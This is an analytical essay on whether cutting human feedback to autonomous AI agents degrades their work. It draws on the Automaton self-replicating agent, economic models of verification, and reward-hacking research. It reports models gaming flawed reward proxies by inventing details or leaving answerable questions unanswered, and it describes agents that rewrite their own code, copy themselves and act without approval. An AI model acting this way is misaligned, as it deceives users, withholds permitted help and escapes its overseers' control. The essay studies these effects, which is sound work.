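# Does Less Human Feedback on Autonomous AI Lower the Quality of Its Output?

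## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, a browser, email or a payment account. Human feedback is any human judgement that can change what such a system does: an instruction, an approval, a correction, a review of the finished work, or a rating that a developer used in training. Agents now take many actions for each one a person looks at, and people disagree about how this affects the quality of the work. Critics think less human review leads to a lot of output that nobody needs. Advocates of autonomy think paying customers, automatic checks and better models can replace human reviewers.

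Two people from the cryptocurrency world argued over these views in a short exchange in February 2026. They were Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, and Sigil Wen, a developer who wanted to build an internet for AI agents. Neither measured anything in the exchange, but Buterin made a claim about cause and effect that can be tested once its terms are defined.

### The Automaton and the objection to it

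On 17 February Wen announced on the social network X that he had made a new kind of AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. He named it the Automaton and published an accompanying essay on "Web 4.0", his term for an internet where most users are agents.

Wen's company, Conway Research, explains the design in the documentation for its code, *Automaton*. When first started, the program generates an Ethereum wallet, which lets it hold and send money, and has its creator enter an opening instruction, the "genesis prompt". It then runs in a loop. On each turn, the program sends a language model the agent's identity, remaining balance and history so far. The model picks an action, the program carries it out (it can run commands on a rented computer, register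 web domains and make payments), and the result goes into the next turn. Between turns, a scheduler called the "heartbeat" periodically checks the balance and runs timed jobs. As money runs low, the program switches to a cheaper model and drops anything nonessential, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

The Automaton can also rewrite its own source code while running. If it does well, it can rent another server, put money in a new wallet, write a genesis prompt for a copy of itself and start the copy.

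In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026), David Christopher of the crypto newsletter Bankless pointed out that most of these parts already existed, and that the novelty is the constraint tying them together, which requires the agent to earn its running costs. Christopher concluded that the design aims at survival rather than the completion of any task.

Buterin replied on 19 February in a post that appears in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He opened with "Bro, this is wrong" and objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. Today, he wrote, that means "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people", and it isn't even a good way of helping people have fun. (Slop is AI output made cheaply and in bulk, with little regard for whether anyone can use it.) He also worried that once AI is powerful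 enough to be dangerous, this approach maximises the risk of an irreversible outcome against humanity.

Press accounts present the post as a fuller argument than it is. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026), for example, attributes to Buterin the argument that a longer loop makes human correction slower and weaker, so the system drifts towards things people don't want, and that the easiest money lies in cheap content that spreads fast and is hard to check. That may well be right, but Buterin's post asserts the result without giving reasons, so evidence for or against this mechanism would not settle whether his claim is true.

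Buterin had made a similar but more general claim in a post of 11 August 2025, which Coinspeaker (2025) reproduces. He complained that developers were trying to make AI as "agentic" as possible, when more paths for human input would give both better output and more safety. He expected this to hold "for quite a while going forward". Both posts therefore limit their claims to a period. In February 2026, the "today" of the later post, Automatons could rent Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Newer models have since overtaken these, and a finding about agents of that strength may not apply to stronger ones.

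### What the defenders answered

Wen mainly argues that AI is now limited by a lack of permission rather than a lack of intelligence. *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency* (Cookie, 2026) relays the essay's examples. A coding agent can write a program but cannot deploy it until its user agrees, and it cannot buy a server, register a domain or pay for its own computing.

On the day of Buterin's post, a host of the technology talk show TBPN pressed Wen on this by asking why people couldn't just give the agent a credit card with a limit (*SaaSpocalypse Cancelled, Palantir’s $17M Jet Bill, WBD x Netflix Latest*, 2026). The host said companies do this with employees, who can spend what they need but must check before spending more than $100 on anything. If the agent went months without a mistake, the host argued, trust should follow. Wen answered that an agent still works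 by permission if what it can do depends on a person giving it a card. He thought an internet without that permission was inevitable because the economic demand for it was so large.

When the hosts brought up Buterin's comment, Wen again argued that this internet is coming anyway, so it is better to build it in the open, where people can watch how it develops and test it, than out of sight.

Wen said that founders pay thousands of dollars for AI coding tools in the hope of making money, and most of the time they don't make any. He expected that "power laws will still apply" to agents, meaning that a small number would take most of the earnings. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes this as most attempts failing while a few compound. Wen did not go as far in the interview as the venture capitalist's argument that the few winners pay for all the losers. That claim needs its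 own evidence, because a skewed distribution can have any total, including a loss.

Nader Dabit, formerly director of developer relations at the crypto company Eigen Labs, defended the project on different grounds. *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment* (Nancy, 2026), an article on the news site PANews, reports his reply. Dabit complained that too many people around Ethereum do research, post, record podcasts and write papers without building anything new. He thinks crypto depends on odd experiments and needs more of them. He said the Automaton might not last, and that if the idea is bad it will fail on its own, but that it has already prompted other people to try the same thing or something better.

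Neither Wen nor Dabit really disputed the sentence about slop. Wen's point about openness concerns safety, and Dabit's concerns whether the experiment was worth running, which it could be even if every Automaton produced rubbish. The Automaton's design comes closest to an answer. Conway Research holds that an Automaton can keep going only through "honest work that others voluntarily pay for". If that is true, the creator doesn't need to check the agent's work, because customers judge it and an agent that makes slop runs out of money. This is also a causal claim, and it contradicts Buterin's.

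### Kinds of human feedback

Buterin did not define "feedback distance". A workable definition is the time and number of steps between an AI's actions and human evaluation of them. These two measures can differ. An agent that takes a thousand steps in ten minutes before anyone looks is close to its user in time but far in steps. An agent that runs for a week but asks before each purchase stays close to its user on spending. Buterin hopes for a brain-computer interface that would keep the distance short. According to Coinspeaker, it would show him content as an AI generates it, measure his reactions and adjust the content immediately.

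It also matters which feedback one means, because "without a human" is not literally true of the Automaton or of any other current agent.

Some human feedback comes during training. People rate or correct a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. The Automaton rents models trained this way, so thousands of human judgements have shaped those models before its creator writes anything. But the raters knew nothing about the particular job, and they can't react to how it is going.

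A person also gives the agent instructions, which state the goal, the limits and perhaps what a good result looks like. An Automaton's instructions are its genesis prompt and a short list of rules that it cannot edit. The rules require it to create genuine value and never to spam. An instruction to be useful is a limited form of feedback, because someone gives it once, before there is any work to judge.

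Feedback during the work means that a person approves or refuses a step, answers a question, or tells the agent it has misunderstood. The TBPN host's example is of this kind. Wen wants to remove the need for such feedback, and Buterin's phrase most naturally refers to it. An autonomous action is a step that an agent takes without prior approval, and nearly all of an Automaton's steps are autonomous in this sense.

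A person can also review the finished work and accept it, reject it or send it back. This counts as feedback only if it can still change that piece or the next one. The Automaton's creator has the right to audit every change the program makes to its code and can read its logs. But the program does not pause for these checks, so the same software may run under close review or none, depending on who started it.

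The last source of feedback is customers, whose decisions to pay, decline or ask for a refund reach the agent as changes in its balance. This signal is reliable in one respect, since people don't often pay for what they don't want, but it is coarse, arrives late and carries no explanation. The balance also changes for reasons unrelated to customers. Wen named trading on prediction markets as one way for an agent to earn, and there the winner's money comes mostly from whoever took the other side of the bet. The TBPN hosts suggested, half joking, that agents might post spam to collect the payouts that platforms give to creators. The balance is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A rising balance shows that an agent is earning money, but not that it is doing the honest work the design calls for. Wen said some Automatons were already making money but gave no figures.

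These differences determine what a study can prove. If removing approvals during the work doesn't change the result, that doesn't mean reviewing the work afterwards is pointless, let alone using human feedback in training.

### Quality and usefulness

Buterin's two posts make slightly different complaints. In August 2025 he said that human input makes for "better output". This is about output quality, or how well a piece of work meets the standard a competent person would apply to it. His February 2026 complaint, that agents fail to solve useful problems, is about usefulness, which depends on whether someone other than the producer wants the output and gains from it.

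Correct work can be useless. An agent might build a flawless booking app that passes every automatic test but has no customers. Conversely, an ugly script that crashes on unusual input may save an accountant an afternoon each week. Full verification means finding out both whether an output is correct and whether it is what was wanted, and a machine check (a test suite, a proof checker, another model) is usually far better at the former. A study showing that agents pass more tests than they used to is therefore evidence about quality, but it is little evidence about whether they produce slop, because slop can be grammatical, bug-free and accurate.

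Demand for agents does not settle the matter either. Nancy reports more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch, and Wen told TBPN that he would load a few thousand dollars of credit and it would be gone within about ten minutes. He interpreted this as demand from the AIs. Many people certainly wanted to run an Automaton, but they could have wanted to do so out of curiosity or greed, even if nobody wanted what it made.

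### What a fair test needs

To test whether less human feedback lowers quality or usefulness, an experimenter has to give the same system the same task with more and with less feedback, and change nothing else. For the Automaton, the experimenter would randomly assign agents with the same model, starting money and genesis prompt to two groups. The agents' creators could comment, approve and correct in only one group.

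Someone independent then has to judge the results without knowing which group they came from. The agent's developer is a poor judge, and so is the person who gave the feedback, who has shaped the work to their own taste and will probably like it better for that. When judging usefulness, the best judge is an intended user, and what that user does with the output is better evidence than what they say about it.

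The experimenter also has to decide what to count. Buterin's complaint seems to be about the typical piece of output, whereas Wen's power laws concern the few best. Both could be right about the same thousand agents, because a rare success hardly shows in an average. But a rare success is worth little if no one can afford to search for it. That concern is behind what economists call the measurability gap, the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to verify. The experimenter should also count human time, because an agent that does better with an expert correcting every step may have improved because the expert did half the work.

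Most of the available evidence falls short of this standard, often for one of a few reasons. The most obvious is that it doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the model's ability. Denis Romanovskiy, an executive at the software company Softswiss whose remarks Nancy reports, thought that the agents of early 2026 lacked the memory, planning and skill with tools for reliable unsupervised work. If so, an Automaton's failures might have little to do with a lack of human feedback and might disappear with a better model. To find out, a study would need to vary the feedback while holding the model fixed, then repeat the comparison with a stronger model to see whether the gap in quality closes.

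Differences in task difficulty can make autonomy look better or worse than it is. People hand over easy jobs and supervise hard ones, which makes autonomy look better. But the most autonomous agents often get assignments like "make money on the internet", at which, as Wen observed, most human founders also fail, even with ample oversight. An Automaton that goes broke is not evidence for Buterin's claim unless someone shows that a supervised one would have stayed solvent.

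Careless users can also produce poor output with little human feedback. Someone who wants ten thousand articles and doesn't mind what is in them will write a vague prompt, skip the review and publish everything. The output will be slop, but the missing feedback may not be the cause, since both result from the user's indifference to quality. If the same user had to approve each article, they would most likely approve them all without checking them.

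## Theory: what happens when checking costs more than producing

Economics offers a possible reason why less human feedback would lead to slop. AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, but judging its quality still takes an expert's time, so people check a shrinking share of what agents make. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this mathematically. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The model describes a whole economy, but its parts also apply to anyone deciding whether to check an agent's work.

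### The two costs

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each with two costs. One is the cost of having an agent do the task:

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

Difficulty is roughly the number of things one has to measure to get a task right, so business strategy counts as difficult. Knowledge includes public science and companies' private data. As computing power grows, the cost falls for every task at once.

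The other is the cost of finding out whether the result is good:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment takes years to prove good or bad. Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by this delay rather than by the time spent reviewing. They reason that whoever approves the work stays responsible for it until the outcome is known, and that someone has to pay for this risk. They divide by experience because an expert can often tell early how the work will turn out.

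But more experienced reviewers also charge more. If a reviewer with twice the experience takes half the time but charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more. Expert review may then be unaffordable for the work that needs it most.

An agent takes over a task when automating it costs less than the wage of a person doing it. A person verifies the result when verifying it costs less than the verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay to be sure of the result. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do for less than a person's wage, minus the share that people can afford to verify.

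### An example with 100 tasks

In a hypothetical economy with 100 tasks of equal size, agents can at first do 40 cheaply, people can afford to verify 50, and 35 are in both groups. Some years later, agents can do 80 cheaply, people can afford to verify 55, and 45 are in both groups.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do it and people can afford to verify it | 35 | 45 |
| Agents can do it but people can't afford to verify it | 5 | 35 |
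| Agents can't do it but people could afford to verify it | 15 | 10 |
| Neither | 45 | 10 |
| Measurability gap | −10 | 25 |

If firms use agents wherever agents are cheap, unverified agent work grows from 5 tasks to 35, even though people have become better at checking.

The gap is a slightly misleading number. Five tasks already go unverified, but a gap of −10 suggests spare capacity because the subtraction also counts the 15 tasks that people could verify but agents can't do. Being able to judge a haircut doesn't help anyone check the security of a payment system. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the danger comes from the tasks in the second row.

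The harm in the model depends on the unverified share of the tasks agents do. This share grows from 5 in 40 (12.5%) to 35 in 80 (about 44%), even though the verifiable share of all tasks rises from 35% to 45%.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to keep widening, because companies can buy computing power quickly and people need years to gain experience. They also think automation reduces experience, because juniors learn to judge work by doing the routine work that agents now do. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at the time people spend on routine work and practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade. If people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and automation cuts the routine work to 10% of their time, experience eventually falls by 60%, and at unchanged wages every check costs two and a half times as much. More practice on simulated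 cases would offset this. Meanwhile, when experts correct an agent, their corrections become training data that makes the next agent cheaper.

### Why firms ship work nobody has checked

Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use an agent even when checking its work costs too much, rather than leave the task to people. The firm saves the wage immediately, whereas the damage from bad work may appear years later and fall mostly on others, such as customers or whoever inherits the code. In the model, a firm picks the verification budget that minimises the cost of checking plus the share of the expected damage it will have to pay for. If courts, insurers and customers can't make it pay for any, the firm does best with the smallest possible budget. Catalini says in *AI just gave you superpowers* (2026), an interview with a16z crypto, a venture capital firm's crypto arm, that it is "perfectly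 rational" to ship AI-generated work that may contain errors, because nobody can verify all of it.

Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. Catalini and colleagues call the cost of undetected bad work a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad work looks just like good work when it arrives. Their examples include an AI tutor that earns high satisfaction scores by giving away the answers, so that students learn little, and an investment fund that makes steady returns by taking on a hidden risk of collapse. A firm also can't keep all the benefits of checking to itself, because its tools and records of past failures help other firms check. Even a fairly careful firm therefore spends less on checking than would be best for everyone.

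If unverified work grows enough, it leads to what Catalini and colleagues call a "hollow economy", in which agents use up capital and computing power to make things that count as output but help nobody. Measured production rises sharply while people have less to consume. The model has a tipping point, beyond which one more agent uses more resources than its verified work adds. Catalini and colleagues think liability law, insurance, better monitoring tools and simulated practice could prevent this by helping checking keep up with production.

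The hollow economy is the problem Buterin complains about, on the scale of a country. The Automaton's defence is that paying customers will weed out bad work, and the model implies that they will if they soon find out the work is bad. An Automaton that sells a broken image converter will get refund requests within the hour, but one that sells investment research could collect fees for years before anyone knew whether the research was any good.

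### Effort follows measurement

All this matters mainly if agents do worse work when no one checks it. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives a reason to suspect that they do. It considers a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks leads the worker to do more of them and, because attention is limited, to put less effort into the others. The paper's example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

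Holmström and Milgrom also worked out how strong the bonus should be. Roughly, it should reflect the value of the measured work minus the value of whatever it crowds out. If an hour of test preparation is worth $30 to a school and displaces an hour of other teaching worth $40, any bonus for test scores does harm, and a flat salary is better even if the tests are perfectly accurate. This result depends on their assumption that teachers do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

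An Automaton resembles a worker on pure commission, since only its balance decides whether it keeps running. The comparison is imperfect because a language model doesn't tire and, after training, has no bonus to work for in the way a person does. Its habits come largely from what its developer rewarded during training, so they depend heavily on how good those training measures were.

Catalini and colleagues, who cite Holmström and Milgrom, expect agents to exploit any difference between the measure and what people want, and experiments on optimising models against a proxy have found that quality declines in this way. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), checks that are accurate, easy to run and hard to game exist only where there are formal rules, as in mathematical proofs, running programs and games. Exploitation is therefore a greater worry for writing or advice, where the measure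 is usually a rating or a sale.

### Weaknesses of the model

The most questionable assumption in the model of Catalini and colleagues is that unchecked work adds nothing to the economy's useful capacity. In the later stage of the example, agents do 35 tasks without verification. If 95% of that work were right, the model would count about 33 tasks' worth of good output as zero. It also counts verified work in full, as though reviewers never missed anything. Because the model assumes that unverified work is useless, it can't be evidence for that claim.

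The same assumption makes it hard to explain why firms ship unchecked work. If the work adds nothing to output, a firm has nothing extra to sell, so it profits only if buyers pay for bad work as though it were good, at least for a while. Catalini and colleagues say this in their text, but their equations don't include such buyers.

The model also uses no data. Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so the paper doesn't show whether the real economy is closer to the first or second column of the table. They leave the full mathematics of several extensions, including the one on firms deploying too much, for a later version.

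In *Import AI 447* (2026), a newsletter on AI research, Clark enjoyed the paper's ideas but asked whether it was "theory slop". Parts of it felt AI-generated to him, especially the economic theory, which seemed to be there more for show than for support, though he added that there was no real way to know. The paper's first page thanks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for "scalable execution" and says that the human authors provided the intent and the verification. The algebra of the basic model is correct and short enough to check by hand, so the doubts are about the model's assumptions.

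It is also unclear how long the gap will last. Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of a16z crypto, said in the firm's interview that the cost of verification is also falling, though more slowly, and that he doesn't think it will always be hard for machines. Catalini expects AI to do much of the checking before a person sees the result, although an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI it checks.

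*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) has a rival formula, in which people have to inspect at least a certain fraction of an agent's output, and that fraction shrinks as they come to trust the agent. If the agent reliably checked its own work, the fraction would approach zero. But the experience people need to learn how far to trust an agent grows in proportion to the amount of work, so they can't skip the checking at the start.

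The difficulty of checking also varies widely between fields. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* (2026), an interviewer asked Catalini whether the theory applies beyond tech work. He replied that software has the fastest feedback and the most automatic tests, but that legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage would follow as AI made more of that work measurable. Until then, results from coding agents probably overstate how well autonomous AI would do in those fields.

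### When a review pays

A simpler rule avoids treating unchecked work as worthless. A review pays when

error rate × detection rate × loss avoided > cost of the review

Suppose an uncaught error costs $200, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and a review costs $10. If the agent gets 10% of jobs wrong, a review saves $16 on average, so it is worth doing. If the agent gets 1% wrong, a review saves only $1.60, which is less than it costs. Reviews break even at an error rate of 6.25%.

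This gives a more definite meaning to Buterin's expectation that human input will improve output "for quite a while". Review of a given kind of work is worth paying for until agents' error rate on it falls below the break-even point, which depends heavily on how much an uncaught error costs. If an uncaught error costs $20,000, the same $10 review is worth paying for at any error rate above about 0.06%. A better model can therefore make review not worth its cost for low-stakes work while it is still needed for high-stakes work.

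The left side of the rule is also a formula for the verification budget, which Catalini and colleagues take as given. As agents make fewer errors, a sensible budget shrinks, fewer tasks are worth verifying, and the measurability gap widens. People therefore can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether they lack the budget for checks they need, which is a serious problem, or no longer need the checks, which is good news.

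A firm will put only its own loss into the formula. If it bears $40 of the $200 loss, a review at the 10% error rate saves it $3.20 but costs $10, so it stops reviewing. Each review would have prevented $16 of damage in total, so skipping it leaves everyone together $6 worse off per job. Slop fits this pattern if unwanted work counts as an error. A pointless article wastes a minute of each reader's time but costs its publisher almost nothing, so the publisher has no reason to spend $10 finding out whether anyone needs it.

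Using the rule requires knowing the agent's error rate, and measuring that takes checking. If an agent's last 300 jobs were all correct, a firm can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Reviewing those jobs at $10 each costs $3,000, and the result goes out of date when the developer changes the model or the kind of work changes. A firm that wants to stop reviewing therefore has to review many jobs first and then keep checking a sample.

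### How errors add up

So far a job has been a single piece of work, either right or wrong. But agents work in many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. The chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Now suppose a check follows every ten steps. A ten-step segment goes wrong about 9.6% of the time. If the check finds and repairs 90% of the faulty segments, just under 1% stay faulty, and the whole job succeeds about 91% of the time. A model with a tenth of the error rate and no checks succeeds about 90% of the time.

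On these assumptions, a good reviewer helps as much as a tenfold improvement in the model. This supports Buterin, since feedback more than doubles the success rate of a given agent. But it also supports people who expect better models to replace feedback, if models do improve tenfold.

With both the better model and the checks, the chance of success is about 99%, but the checks are now worth less. Ten checks at $10 each cost $100. With the weaker model, they raise the chance of success by 54 percentage points, so they are worth buying if a finished job is worth more than about $185. With the better model, they add 8.5 points, so the job has to be worth more than about $1,170.

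The arithmetic doesn't prove that checks along the way are better than one at the end. If a single final review could repair 90% of failed jobs, the success rate would be about 94%, with a tenth as many reviews. But a hundred steps built on a mistake are usually harder to repair than ten. Suppose the reviewer always spots a fault, but the only remedy is to redo all the work since the last check. The agent then needs about 273 steps on average to deliver a correct job with one check at the end, compared with about 111 if it is checked after every ten steps.

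The calculation also leaves out the agent's ability to notice and fix its own mistakes. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat the failed action (Kwa and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). But agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or they had to seek out relevant information. Self-correction may therefore be weakest on jobs where outside checking would help most.

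### Whether errors come at a constant rate

Real steps are not equally risky, but the assumption that they are might still be close enough. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that it was, using METR's data on how long people took to do 170 mostly technical tasks and how often agents succeeded at them.

In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. The agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long.

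Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. Ord's formula predicts that it would reach 80% success on tasks of up to 19 minutes, but the measured figure was 15. These times are long out of date, but the ratio between the 50% and 80% lengths is still a useful test of the formula. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% lengths were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% lengths. Ord's formula gives a ratio of about three, which is somewhat optimistic.

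Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's results followed a different curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate of failure would predict only about 6%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes, but a mixture of more and less able people would produce the same pattern.

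In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allowed the risk to rise or fall as the task went on. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets how long the agent typically lasts and k sets how the risk changes. If k is 1, the risk is constant, as in the half-life model, and if k is below 1, the risk falls. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

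With k at 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds 35% of the time on two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under the half-life model. But its predicted performance on short tasks is much worse. It reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about three seconds, rather than 52 seconds. Ord warned that another curve, which fits the data slightly better, makes the 99% length 20 times longer. So no one really knows how long an agent can work unchecked with the reliability that many jobs require.

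More fundamentally, Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves can't show whether the risk falls during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk per step and the other half carry a 20% risk. At the first step the average risk is 10.5%. By the eleventh step most of the hard tasks have already failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 3%, although no task has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

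There is also evidence against independence. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs on METR's tasks, in which an agent's runs on a given task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Errors evidently cluster in particular tasks, so running the agent again helps less than calculations that assume independence would predict. A reviewer who can tell which tasks are hard should spend most of their time on them.

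Zhao also tested directly whether a step stays equally hard when it belongs to a longer task. AI models worked through a chain of small sums, each using the previous answer. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

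Three further experiments gave the same result. The effect was largest with a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. The main cause seems to have been the longer input, since longer chains came with longer lists of numbers to read. Zhao estimates that this explained essentially all of the loss on Qwen3-8B and about half on gpt-oss-20b. The risk of error also rose during the long tasks, as far fewer runs stayed correct to the end than would have with a constant error rate. Ord had concluded the opposite from METR's data.

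These were small models doing artificial sums without tools, so stronger agents may behave differently. If the effect also occurs in stronger agents, one that is 99% reliable per step on short tasks will complete 100 steps correctly less than 37% of the time. Checks that also split a job into short pieces, each with a short input, would then be worth more than the calculation suggests. However, *On economics of ASI agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if the risk is highest at the start of a task, each new agent starts at the point where it is most likely to make mistakes. Zhao's method could show which effect is larger for a given agent, because it records whether the work is still correct at the same point in tasks of different lengths.

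## Experiments on models that learn from or build on machine output

Holmström and Milgrom expected effort to go to whatever is measured. Machine learning researchers have tested a version of this by optimising a model against an imitation of human judgement and checking how real quality changes. Others have let models build on machine output that no one judged. These experiments concern training loops and generation loops, not agents doing jobs, so what they imply for an unreviewed agent depends on how closely its work resembles such a loop.

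### Optimising against an imitation of human judgement

Developers can't ask a person to rate every answer a chatbot gives during training. Instead, they collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers, and train a second model to predict those choices. The chatbot then learns to get high scores from this "reward model", which is a proxy for the people. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

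Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against such a proxy. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller proxies of various sizes. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

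They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Either way, both scores rose at first. Then the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. These curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

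reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how quickly the improvement wears off. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

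Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but a larger chatbot didn't solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues kept the same proxy and optimised a model five times the size, the model gave better answers overall but gained less from the optimisation, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance. A better model can therefore still be limited by a poor proxy.

### Why quality rises and then falls

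Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both vary equally. Only half of any gain in the proxy score is then a real gain in quality. Quality still rises with the score, so this simple kind of noise can't make it fall.

Quality falls only if the proxy greatly overrates some bad answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. A good one (quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) each come up 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) comes up 2% of the time. The proxy ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, so it looks reliable in ordinary use. But it gives the bad answer the highest score because of an irrelevant feature.

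The paper optimises by making high-scoring answers more probable, but the effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-n:

| Answers to choose from | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.47 |

A set of four answers usually includes a good one and rarely includes a bad one. A set of 100 includes a bad one 87% of the time, and the proxy then always picks it.

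The proxy's mistakes about the best-looking answers therefore matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies with different kinds of error and found that a proxy that misjudges the top answers can look acceptable under light optimisation but fails badly under heavy optimisation. A proxy that ranks the best answers correctly is good enough, even if it misjudges poor ones. A reviewer with little time should probably spend it on the highest-scoring outputs, even though these seem to need it least.

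### Whether this still happens

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 set-up with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), more than ten times the size of the original. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true quality that each could reach. It grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow growth. Their theory gives an upper limit:

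gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, K is how far the optimised model may move from the original (measured as KL divergence), and σ is how much answers vary in quality. If p is 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Optimising the model harder than the data support does not improve it and may make it worse.

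So more feedback raises the quality that optimisation can safely reach, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make over-optimisation worse, but they did not test agents. They also used no human raters, and they selected among answers rather than training a model.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. True quality levelled off instead of collapsing, but 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score did not reflect real improvement. They attribute the levelling off to a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues had left this penalty out of most of their runs after finding that it worked much like stopping training early. Developers can apparently avoid the fall in quality by limiting optimisation, but they still get much less improvement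 than the proxy score suggests.

The models' behaviour also shows how a bad proxy can produce slop. Wang and colleagues tested models trained against two proxies that could not check facts. One proxy gave high scores to confident detail. When asked about laws, novels and towns that don't exist, models trained against it invented details at least 97% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% before training. The other proxy gave high scores to a show of diligence. Models trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

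### How often a better judge needs to look

Wang and colleagues also varied how often a better judge checked the answers during training, so their experiment comes closest of these to testing Buterin's claim. On a random share of answers, the gold judge's score replaced the proxy's, and the model lost points if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. The penalty was larger when checks were rarer, which kept the expected penalty the same. Other AI models then compared the model's answers from before and after this training.

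| Share of answers checked | How often the judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 67.2% |
| 5% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 71.4% |
| All (no fines) | 75.7% |

Checking 5% of answers, with a fine, achieved almost half the improvement of checking all of them. Without the fine, the same rate of checking reached only 68.0%. Two common automatic fixes, penalizing long answers and taking the lower of two proxies' scores, did worse than no checks.

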